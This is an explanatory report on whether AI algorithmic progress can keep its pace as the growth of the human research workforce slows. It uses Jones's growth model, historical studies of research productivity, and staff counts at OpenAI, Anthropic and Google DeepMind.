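# Can a growing AI research workforce sustain algorithmic progress, and when does the talent pool run out?

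## The claim that AI progress needs an ever larger research workforce

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for two broad reasons. Companies train them with more computing power ("compute"), and researchers find better algorithms, which produce a more capable model with the same compute. The number of people looking for better algorithms has grown very quickly in the 2020s. Some forecasters think it has to keep growing quickly just to maintain the pace of discovery. Only so many people could do this work, so if the forecasters are right, the pace will eventually drop unless AI systems take over a good part of the research.

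This matters because many forecasts of AI extend a trend line, and the line continues only if the inputs behind it keep growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete and projects its exponential growth forward. It warns that the inputs, including labour, will not grow at the same rates forever, and that growth could slow in recruiting pipelines, chip production, investment or energy. AI that speeds up AI research would instead make the trend steeper. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, disputes that depend heavily on the pace of software improvement include when artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as people) will arrive and whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate.

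### Compute, algorithms and efficiency

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods, training techniques or data handling that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. Its examples include the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and smaller changes such as pruning the training data.

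*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the ratio in an economic model as algorithmic efficiency, *A*, the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. One example uses GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700. *A* therefore rose 700-fold, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

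In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Benjamin Todd estimates in round numbers that developers use four times as much training compute each year, and that better algorithms make that compute three times as effective. These gains multiply, so "effective compute", the amount a developer would have needed with the older methods, grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under two years. If algorithms stopped improving while compute kept quadrupling each year, it would take about three years and four months. Better algorithms therefore account for somewhat less than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023, also found that added compute had contributed more than better algorithms.

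The research workforce is the people whose work improves AI algorithms. Research effort also includes experiment compute and AI systems that do research themselves. Experiment compute is the computing power used to try out ideas, rather than for the final training run or serving customers. AI systems are already a growing part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

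### Todd's argument, step by step

Todd published his essay for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The essay is mainly about when AGI might arrive, and the argument about researchers takes up only a few paragraphs near the end.

Todd starts from the premise that each algorithmic discovery makes the next one harder. He concludes that a constant rate of progress ultimately requires an exponentially growing research workforce. "Constant" here must mean a constant percentage, so if efficiency triples this year, it triples again next year. Todd asserts the need for exponential growth without deriving it, but economists support it. Cunningham and colleagues find the same requirement in the record of older industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which they interpret using a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

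The workforce seems to have grown exponentially so far. Todd cites OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a count of machine learning papers that has roughly doubled every two years. The revised essay still uses the March 2025 staff figure, so it leaves out any change in the eighteen months before the revision.

If the workforce needs to double every one to three years, he goes on, that growth can last only until the talent pool runs out. The talent pool is everyone who could do research on the most capable AI models now or after feasible retraining, whether or not they do it today. This step follows because no finite group of people can keep doubling. But "one to three years" is a very wide range. An illustrative workforce of 10,000 would grow to about 10 million in a decade if it doubled every year, but to about 100,000 if it doubled every three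 years. The smaller figure is demanding but not absurd.

Todd thinks that workforce growth can easily continue to the end of the 2020s and will probably start to slow in the early 2030s. He presents this as his own reading and gives no estimate of the pool's size to support it. Progress need not slow, he adds, if AI can substitute for human researchers by then. The result is a race between AI's growing ability to do research and the dwindling supply of people, which he expects to reach a decisive point between 2028 and 2032.

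Todd also argues that slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress, because more compute lets researchers run more experiments. He thinks there is a good chance that compute growth will start to slow after 2028, as chip factories and power supply reach their limits. By his dates, compute may well become scarce before researchers do.

### Cause, duration and consequences

The argument combines three questions that need separate answers: whether workforce growth causes AI progress, how long that growth can last, and what happens when it slows.

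Staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency have risen over the same years, but this does not show that researchers produced the gains. Something else could have driven both, such as experiment compute or money. Part of the causation may also run from progress to staff, because better models attract investment, which pays for hiring.

Steady growth in the number of researchers is also a poor explanation for some of the gains, because they came in two large jumps. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the move from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer. Most of the remainder came from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data. A larger field may still raise the odds that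 somebody makes such a jump. Their measurements cover only pre-training, the first, general stage of training, so they do not show how much a larger workforce contributed to the later surge in reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct answers).

Even where researchers do cause progress, twice as many researchers may not produce twice as much. Epoch AI explains in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra people help only to the extent that they can divide the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

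How long the growth can last depends on the current number of researchers, how fast that number must rise, and the size of the talent pool. Because the growth is exponential, a pool ten times as large as assumed would allow only a little over three more doublings, which means about three more years if the workforce doubles annually and ten more years if it doubles every three years. Growth would presumably slow well before the pool ran out, since employers would first face rising pay and weaker candidates.

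It is uncertain how fast the workforce must grow. Cunningham and colleagues assume, in what they call a very rough calibration, that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both triple each year. If that one-for-one relation holds and people and compute have to grow in step, a workforce that doubled every year would support only a doubling of efficiency each year, and one that doubled every three years would support annual gains of about 26 per cent. Todd's range may therefore be too slow for the threefold annual gains he describes. Compute that grows faster than the workforce could cover part of the gap, but how much depends on how well compute can substitute for researchers, which nobody has measured convincingly.

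Researchers would keep making discoveries even if their number stopped growing. If ideas keep getting harder to find, though, each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last. How much progress would be lost depends on which input is the binding constraint, the one whose scarcity currently limits the pace. If that input is compute for experiments, the loss would be small because additional researchers would have added little.

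For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research organisation Forethought interviewed AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour. They expected the time needed to run experiments to remain a limit, but guessed that progress might still be 2 to 20 times faster because better-designed experiments would yield more insight from the same compute. They stressed how uncertain they were. On their view, labour and compute both matter, and a shortage of researchers would slow progress but not stop it. Todd estimates that if growth in compute and in the workforce both slow dramatically, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years.

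### Who counts as a researcher

All of this depends on whom one counts. Here, the research workforce means the people who improve the algorithms, whether they work at AI companies or elsewhere. The easiest number to find for an AI company is its total number of employees, which includes people in sales, law, recruitment and customer support. Technical staff are a narrower group, but many of them build products or keep data centres running. Todd himself finds it hard to define the workforce that is truly advancing capabilities, as distinct from people who sell the product or do other machine learning research.

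The three counts can grow at different rates. If a company grows from 300 employees to 3,000 while its algorithm researchers go from 150 to 600, its headcount has risen tenfold but its research workforce only fourfold. Anyone who used the headcount figure would greatly overstate the growth in research labour behind the company's progress, and so greatly underestimate how productive each researcher had been. Headcount can also understate the growth in research labour, if a company moves existing staff from products into research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that employee headcount does not necessarily track researcher headcount, and they ask AI companies to publish staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior staff.

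Growth theory, the history of other industries and measurements of algorithmic efficiency are relevant to whether more researchers cause more progress. Staff and publication records show how fast the workforce has grown, but they can't establish what that growth achieved. Data on degrees, migration and pay are relevant to how much longer the growth can continue. Spending records, interviews with researchers and studies of AI doing AI research are useful for assessing the consequences of a slowdown. Projections combine all of this evidence with assumptions about how the inputs will grow.

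## Growth theory and other industries: why each discovery is harder than the last

Growth theories from around 1990 implied that a country with more researchers would grow faster. Rich countries kept adding researchers for decades, but their economies grew no faster. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that this happens because discoveries become harder as knowledge accumulates, so a growing number of researchers may only keep growth steady.

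### The Jones model

Cunningham and colleagues apply Jones's model to AI. If its two exponents are constant, the model is a single equation:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the research workforce, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency is rising at a given moment. The argument depends on the exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta).

λ describes how much extra people help when they join. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers are only about 1.4 times as fast, and a laboratory would need four times its staff to double its speed. Economists call the shortfall a duplication penalty, because people who work at the same time partly repeat each other.

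β describes how past progress affects present research. Suppose β is 1. Then *A* drops out of the right-hand side, and an unchanged team adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency starts at 100 and the team adds 100 a year, its gain is 100 per cent in the first year, 50 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. If β lies between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries do help, and the yearly additions get larger. They still grow more slowly than *A* itself, so the percentage gain shrinks. Above 1, even the absolute additions get smaller.

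"Harder to find" can therefore mean two things. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes the exponent on past progress as φ, which equals 1−β. He describes research as getting harder if φ is below zero, meaning that the same effort yields a smaller absolute improvement than before. Charles Jones's conclusion requires only that φ be below one. If φ is between zero and one, the same effort yields a larger absolute improvement each year, but the field still needs more researchers to maintain its percentage growth. Todd's argument is about a constant percentage rate, so it also requires only that φ be below one.

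To see how fast the workforce has to grow, divide both sides of the equation by *A*. The left-hand side becomes the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = L^λ · A^(−β)

More people raise the growth rate, and a higher level of efficiency lowers it. If the workforce grows at a steady rate g_L, the first factor rises at the rate λ·g_L, while the second falls at the rate β·g_A. Growth holds steady when these cancel out, which gives

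g_A = (λ/β) · g_L

Efficiency growth tends towards this rate by itself. If efficiency rises faster, research gets harder more quickly than hiring can offset, and growth slows. If it rises more slowly, hiring more than offsets the added difficulty, and growth picks up.

The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. With an *r* of 1, efficiency can triple every year only if the workforce also triples every year. With an *r* of 2, the workforce needs to grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and with an *r* of 0.5 it needs to grow ninefold a year. Estimates of *r* for AI, which come from measurements of algorithmic efficiency, vary a good deal.

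A one-time increase in the size of the workforce can bring progress forward, but it doesn't permanently speed it up. If the whole field doubled its research staff overnight and then grew at its old rate, progress would speed up for a while and then return to its earlier pace. With an *r* of 1, efficiency would end up twice as high as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a permanent lead of about seven and a half months.

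If the workforce stays constant, whether growth slows or speeds up depends only on β. If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If β is zero, growth is steady and exponential, a case Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge because the slightest change in β ends it. If β is below zero, each discovery makes the next so much easier that growth speeds up with no extra people, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In the studies they cite, β is above zero for software and AI algorithms, as it is for the older industries, so growth would slow under a constant workforce unless AI systems themselves added to the research effort.

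### What happens if the workforce stops growing

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year and the research workforce then stops growing. With *L* fixed, the growth rate *t* years later is

g(t) = g0 / (1 + β·g0·t)

The starting rate, g0, is a continuous rate, so a threefold yearly gain corresponds to the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Adding up the growth within each year gives these results:

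| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | No freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in year 1 | 2.1x | 2.4x | 3x |
| Gain in year 2 | 1.5x | 1.8x | 3x |
| Gain in year 3 | 1.3x | 1.6x | 3x |
| Gain in year 10 | 1.1x | 1.2x | 3x |
| Total gain over ten years | 12x | 42x | about 59,000x |

Progress never stops, but most of the slowdown comes early. With a β of 1, efficiency growth falls to about a third a year by the third year. The gap over a decade is enormous, but the last column is hardly a realistic alternative because, with an *r* of 1, the workforce would have to grow 59,000-fold too.

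The two middle columns are compatible with the same *r*, which is 1 whether λ and β are both 1 or both 0.5. In either case, efficiency and research effort would grow at the same rate while the workforce was growing steadily, and the difference would appear only after hiring stopped. So even a good estimate of *r* is not enough to predict how quickly a shortage of researchers would slow progress. For a given *r*, a heavier duplication penalty means a milder slowdown, because the people who could no longer be hired would have contributed less.

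The starting rate of progress makes little difference to the yearly gain after a few years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, puts the yearly gain at about threefold over the past decade but also cites an estimate of sixfold for recent models. With a β of 1, a field that stopped growing when its yearly gain was sixfold would gain about 2.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.4x in the third. By then its yearly gain would be only slightly higher than that of a field that stopped growing at threefold, because a field that makes discoveries faster also reaches the harder problems sooner.

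At the old pace of threefold a year, efficiency rises ninefold in two years. After a freeze, the same gain takes a little over seven years if β is 1, and a little over three and a half if β is 0.5. In his essay for 80,000 Hours, Todd guessed that two years of progress might take five to seven years. That is within the same range, although he meant AI progress as a whole and assumed that compute growth would slow too.

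A complete freeze is also an extreme case. If workforce growth instead slowed to one doubling every three years, with λ and β both equal to 1, the yearly gains would be about 2.2x, 1.7x and 1.5x, and would eventually settle at 1.26x. The benefit of continued hiring builds up slowly, so the first-year gain is barely larger than under a freeze.

These calculations hold every research input fixed, because *L* is the only one in the equation. Cunningham and colleagues also use a version that replaces *L* with total research effort, which grows at the average rate of its components, weighted by each component's share of spending. Suppose that people and experiment compute each take half of the research budget. If the number of people freezes while experiment compute keeps tripling every year, research effort still grows by a factor of about 1.7 a year. With an *r* of 1, the yearly gain in efficiency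 would eventually settle at about 1.7x as well. This slowdown is much gentler than the one in the table, but it may be too gentle, because it assumes that each group of researchers can keep making good use of compute that triples every year.

### Why research gets harder

β is a summary of rising difficulty and offers no explanation for it. Economists have several, and they have different implications for a field that is short of people.

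The simplest explanation is that researchers try the easy, promising ideas first, so those that remain are on average harder or less useful. Some lines of work also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, all future work on it can at most double its speed.

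Progress on one part of a system also makes further progress on that part less valuable. If a training process has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, making one stage ten times as efficient reduces the total from 2 units to 1.1, an overall gain of about 1.8x. Making that stage free would only reduce the total to 1. Any further gain would have to come from the other stage, which may be the one researchers had avoided. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern to produce "growth spurts" when AI helps with some parts of research more than others, but the same arithmetic applies when people do the work.

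Another explanation is that as knowledge accumulates, each researcher can master a smaller share of it. Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge and connects it with increasingly narrow expertise. Newcomers can study for longer before they contribute, which leaves them fewer productive years, or they can specialise. If they specialise, projects that draw on several specialities need larger teams, which have to spend time coordinating.

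If the burden of knowledge is a large part of the problem, it worsens a talent shortage by raising the number of people a discovery requires and lengthening the time needed to train them. It is also easier to relieve than the exhaustion of easy ideas. Better textbooks and software tools can lighten it, and Benjamin Jones suggests that AI's capacity to combine wide-ranging knowledge may help overcome human limits. A new method can also make old expertise unnecessary. For example, someone who joined the field after the transformer replaced the LSTM did not have to learn every refinement of the older network. Researchers can use publication records to test whether the burden is rising in AI.

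Duplication makes a large workforce less productive at a given moment, but it does not make next year's problems harder than this year's, so it belongs to λ rather than β in the equation. Duplication and rising difficulty are hard to tell apart in historical data because both lower output per researcher, and the workforce usually grows while the field advances.

The penalty may also grow with the size of the workforce. Jones's equation has a constant λ, so each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from ten people to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. His example is a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it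 in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of those steps cannot begin until others end.

Trammell instead treats useful research effort as the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw supply of researchers, equipment and compute. The other is "parallelization technology", his term for whatever lets people divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. If parallelization technology is the smaller quantity, additional researchers achieve nothing until the tools or the organisation improve. In Jones's equation, λ falls to zero at that point.

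Trammell identifies two obvious limits of this kind in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Having more chips lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening any one of them takes a technical advance such as faster chips. The second limit is coordination. Members of a very large group have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and spread out across the promising directions.

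Benjamin Jones models research as a collection of interdependent tasks, in which strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in another. In the most extreme version, the weakest task alone determines how fast research advances. A company that hired thousands of programmers but no one who could choose good experiments would then gain little. If this model is right, measuring the talent pool with a single number is misleading, because the pool could run out of one skill while others remained plentiful.

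Trammell thinks that, historically, a lack of research inputs has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of using them in parallel. He is mainly concerned with AI researchers, whose number could rise far faster than any human workforce. His argument therefore gives little reason to think that hiring more human researchers has already become useless, but it does give a reason not to assume that λ would stay constant with far more researchers.

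He also proposes a way to measure the limit. Experimenters could give groups of AI agents of different sizes the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed period. All the groups would start from the same level of knowledge, so differences between them would mostly reflect λ. This is harder to isolate in historical data because the workforce and the difficulty rise together. Trammell notes that the question has barely been studied.

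### The record of older industries

Charles Jones later joined three other economists to test the theory against history in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). They treat growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, so research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. A dollar spent on equipment therefore counts the same as a dollar spent on salaries, so their measure is closer to total research effort than to a headcount.

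Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip at regular intervals. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, says this happened every two years for half a century. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate was about the same, research productivity had fallen to less than one eighteenth of its earlier level.

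They found declines elsewhere too. For crops, they compared the growth in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with the research devoted to improving them. In medicine, they looked at new drugs and at the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease. They also followed individual companies, comparing research spending with growth in measures such as sales. Some companies were exceptions, but research effort generally rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply.

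This is good evidence that steady percentage growth tends to need a growing research effort. It is much weaker evidence that the effort must grow as fast as Todd has in mind, because a modest rate of hiring was enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find in the chip industry. An 18-fold increase in research effort over roughly 45 years is a little over four doublings, or about one per decade, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times per decade. This is an *r* of around 5 in Jones's terms. If AI research had the same returns, efficiency could triple every year with a workforce that doubled only about every three years, which is the slow end of Todd's range.

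These figures may also overstate how much research progress required. Chipmakers' sales grew enormously over the period, so they could afford more research. Some of the extra staff may have duplicated each other's work, and others may have worked on goals that transistor counts don't measure, such as lower power use. If so, the doubling could have continued with fewer people, and the true rise in difficulty was smaller than 18-fold.

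Percentage growth may be an unfair measure of whether agricultural science is in decline. A crop whose yield rises by the same number of bushels every year has a falling percentage growth rate, although farmers may see nothing wrong with the research. But percentage growth is the right measure for a forecast that extends an exponential trend in AI, because an exponential trend requires a constant percentage growth rate.

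### Whether new lines of research solve the problem

A more serious objection is that these studies follow technologies that already exist. Researchers who exhaust one approach move to another. Anyone who studied only steam engines would have seen research productivity fall towards zero and missed the gains from electricity. Research as a whole could in principle remain as productive as ever even if productivity fell in every individual line of research.

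Todd describes something like this in AI, where each time a source of progress seemed about to run out, another took over. When the gains from larger pre-training runs appeared to be slowing in 2024, companies turned to training models to reason with reinforcement learning. He says a new driver of this kind has appeared every one or two years, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning or the transformer, about every ten. He thinks this is more than luck, because researchers can tell when a method is reaching diminishing returns and start looking for a replacement.

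Bloom and colleagues answer the general objection by running the same calculation for the whole United States economy, which includes new industries as well as old ones. If new lines of research made up for exhausted ones, total research productivity should have held steady, but it fell too. Research effort has multiplied since the 1930s, and the economy's productivity growth has not risen with it. Economy-wide figures are an imprecise test, since economic productivity depends on much besides research, and a drug that lengthens lives may hardly affect it. Still, they make it difficult to argue that new fields have generally offset the growing difficulty of research in old ones.

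Todd doesn't claim that AI is an exception. He expects new drivers to keep arriving as long as the compute and research talent devoted to AI keep rising, which Jones's model also predicts. The model would be in doubt if new drivers kept arriving at the same rate, and with the same effect, after the workforce stopped growing. So far, the workforce has been growing rapidly. If drivers still arrive every one or two years while many more people look for them, and each has about as much effect as the last, then each driver now takes more researchers to find.

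Some discoveries may be worth more than others, though. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of the coding, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Reinforcement learning may have been a bigger discovery than earlier ones. But some of its effect came from a shift of resources that companies cannot repeat. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half, so its compute can now grow only about as fast as total training compute. This looks like a growth spurt in the sense Cunningham and colleagues describe, and it is unclear how much of the faster pace will last.

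The disagreement also depends on how much of AI's progress comes from large advances. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes, while Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they measured to the transformer (see the previous section). If small changes dominate, a smooth equation like Jones's describes the field fairly well from year to year, and a shortage of researchers should show up fairly quickly. If a few large advances dominate, the equation can at best describe an average over decades. And if such advances come only about once in ten years, as Todd says, there have been too few to show whether they are taking longer to arrive.

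## Staff records: how fast the frontier laboratories have grown

Todd's argument and Jones's model both depend on the growth rate of the research workforce. The obvious source for that rate is staff counts at the frontier laboratories, the companies or divisions that train the most capable general AI models. In recent years, total staff has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year at Google DeepMind and about 2.7 a year at Anthropic. The number of researchers has probably grown somewhat more slowly.

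### The headcounts

Anthropic has the firmest numbers because it had to file a prospectus in 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site that draws on the prospectus, reports about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, up about 170 per cent in a year. The figure of 5,300 also appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which draws on an amended version, reports that headcount rose more than fivefold over those 21 months.

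A rise of 170 per cent means 2.7 times as many people, so Anthropic must have had about 1,960 employees in September 2025. Its staff therefore slightly more than doubled in the first nine months of 2025, growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and grew at the same rate over the next twelve months. At that rate, staff numbers double in a little over eight months.

OpenAI's numbers come mostly from the press. The earliest count that Epoch AI cites from its database of AI companies is 52 people in 2016, from a tax form that covers everyone employed there at any time that year. Todd's two counts are about 300 in 2021 and about 3,000 in March 2025. Another count is 770 in November 2023, when more than 700 employees threatened to leave with Sam Altman, the chief executive the board had dismissed. *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leadership (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026), puts the total at roughly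 4,000 in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of about 4,500 in March.

These figures imply a marked slowdown. OpenAI's staff nearly quadrupled in the sixteen months to March 2025, a rate of about 2.8-fold a year, but grew only 1.5-fold in the following year.

Google DeepMind had about 6,700 employees in 2025 and was growing about 1.4-fold a year, but this estimate is much weaker because it is based on few headcounts, half of them from one source. Google also merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in 2023. A series spanning the merger would count Brain's staff as growth, although they were already doing AI research at Google.

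| Laboratory | Date | Employees | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | 52 | Tax form |
| OpenAI | 2021 | about 300 | Todd's essay |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | 770 | Press |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | about 3,000 | Todd's essay |
| OpenAI | January 2026 | about 4,000 | Press |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press, unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | December 2024 | about 940 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | about 1,960 | Calculated from the prospectus |
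| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 | Prospectus |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | about 6,700 | Mostly market research and press |

There is too little public data on the other laboratories to calculate their growth rates. In 2025 the latest staff estimates for Meta's AI division, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were all smaller than those for the three laboratories in the table. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has a staff of 22,000 according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner*, a Turkish report based on one by CNN, but most of them presumably build rockets and satellites. Epoch AI left Alibaba out of its database for lack of data. The database has 51 staff counts for eleven companies, an average of fewer than five each.

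### Why the sources disagree

In 2025, market-research firms put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400, roughly twice the number in press reports. They build these estimates partly from profiles on professional networking sites. The higher figure is very hard to believe, because it would mean that OpenAI lost almost half of its staff by January 2026, when Palazzolo and Muppidi counted roughly 4,000. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher numbers.

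Sources also disagree about growth rates. Estimates from 2025 that relied heavily on market research showed OpenAI's staff growing 2.0 times a year and Anthropic's 2.4 times. Epoch AI's data at the time, drawn from company statements and the press, implied 1.7 times for OpenAI and 3 times for Anthropic. Over five years, a workforce would grow to 14 times its original size at 1.7 times a year and 243 times at 3 times a year.

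Anthropic's prospectus provides a check on the market-research method. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work In Anthropic Statistics By Revenue And Region (2026)* (2026) reproduces quarterly counts from Revelio Labs, one of these firms. Revelio counted 1,314 people at Anthropic in the last quarter of 2024, about 40 per cent more than the prospectus reports, and 2,403 in the third quarter of 2025, about 23 per cent more. The excess rose only from about 370 people to about 440. Because it grew more slowly than the company did, Revelio's numbers overstate Anthropic's size but understate its growth rate.

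Some of the extra people probably never worked at Anthropic. Revelio's regional breakdown lists 121 Anthropic employees in Sub-Saharan Africa and 170 in South Asia, where the median salary is $16,000, compared with $220,000 in North America. Sci-Tech Today's *How Many People Work in Anthropics?* (2026) gives an older count, which placed 123 of 1,035 employees in India in September 2024. Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that a year later Anthropic was still only planning its first Asian office, in Tokyo. The extra profiles may belong to contractors, or to people who build products on Anthropic's models and name it as their employer. Epoch AI would leave out both groups because it tries to count only full-time, permanent staff.

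Press figures are also often out of date by the time they appear. Epoch AI warns that a published staff count may be months old. At a company that grows 2.7-fold a year, a three-month-old count is about 22 per cent too low. This may be why reports of Anthropic's size in December 2025 differ so much. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives roughly 2,300 employees for the end of that year, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* gives 3,000. If staff numbers grew steadily between the prospectus dates, the true number would have been about 2,500.

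The press counts are clearly the better guide for OpenAI. For Anthropic, both 2025 growth estimates were fairly close to the 2.7 that the prospectus supports.

### How many of the staff do research

None of these companies regularly publishes how many people work on algorithms, but their job advertisements provide indirect evidence. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the leading laboratories' open roles in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research made up only 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

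If actual hiring followed those shares, the research workforce would grow much more slowly than the company. Suppose that OpenAI had 1,000 researchers (an illustrative figure) among its 4,500 employees, and then hired 3,500 more people, 7 per cent of them for research. Its headcount would rise 1.8-fold, but its research staff only 1.25-fold.

But Denain and Hutcheson point out that openings describe the roles a company wants to fill rather than its current staff, and that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Some research advertisements seem to stay up permanently, so they can bring in many people while still counting as one opening each. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial record of the company's job board, showed that an advertisement for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been open for more than three years.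 The study also gives no research share for the year before, so it doesn't show whether that share has fallen, or by how much.

Anthropic's own employment records suggest a much milder shift. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes an Anthropic Institute study which found that technical employees fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the company's staff in a year. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that total headcount tripled over about the same period. Technical staff therefore grew about 2.75-fold and other staff about 3.4-fold, so using total headcount as a stand-in for technical staff would overstate technical growth only slightly.

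This is better evidence than the advertisements because it describes people who work at the company, but it doesn't separate researchers from other staff. If Anthropic hired mostly product engineers, its research staff could have grown far less than 2.75-fold.

Job titles don't help much to separate the two groups. The older market-research count labelled 377 of Anthropic's 1,035 people as engineers and only 40 as researchers, which is implausibly few for a company whose main work was developing new models. AI companies often give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", and much of the work of improving algorithms is writing code for experiments. A narrow definition of a researcher would miss many people who belong in the research workforce.

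Growth at one research site is also a poor guide to growth across the whole company. OpenAI's British subsidiary, which does research and development for the American parent, doubled its average staff from 55 to 110 in 2025, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), an article about the subsidiary's filings in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. Its research and development spending rose from £48.2 million to £117.8 million. The subsidiary's staff grew faster than OpenAI's as a whole did in the year to March 2026, but it has under 3 per cent of OpenAI's employees, and some of the new staff may have moved from other offices.

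Companies also differ in whom they count as staff. xAI had 27 openings for people to label or produce training data, work that the other laboratories tend to buy from contractors. OpenAI's headcount includes its sales staff, but DeepMind's excludes the Google staff who sell its models. Comparing total staff therefore probably makes OpenAI look larger relative to DeepMind than comparing research staff would.

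Headcounts don't include AI systems. By August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research teams were working 19 hours for every hour worked by the people on those teams. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than a researcher's, but total research effort has surely grown faster than the number of people.

### Growth of the companies and growth of the field

When someone moves from one frontier laboratory to another, the new employer's headcount rises but the total across the laboratories stays the same. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes several later arrivals. Jan Leike, for example, had co-led a safety research team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, came from Johns Hopkins University but had already advised OpenAI on research. Anthropic's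 chief technology officer, Rahul Patil, came from the payments company Stripe. He is new to the frontier laboratories, but he manages engineering, so his arrival may have added little to algorithm research.

OpenAI recruits in the same way. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent AI researcher from Meta, the head of Google Cloud's partner programme and the marketing chief of the software company ServiceNow. All three raise OpenAI's headcount, but only the researcher clearly belongs to the research workforce, and that hire left Meta with one fewer researcher.

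Senior people also leave to start new laboratories. FutureSearch names Mira Murati and John Schulman at Thinking Machines Lab and Ilya Sutskever at Safe Superintelligence, all formerly at OpenAI. A count of staff at only the largest companies would show these departures as losses, although the people are still doing frontier research.

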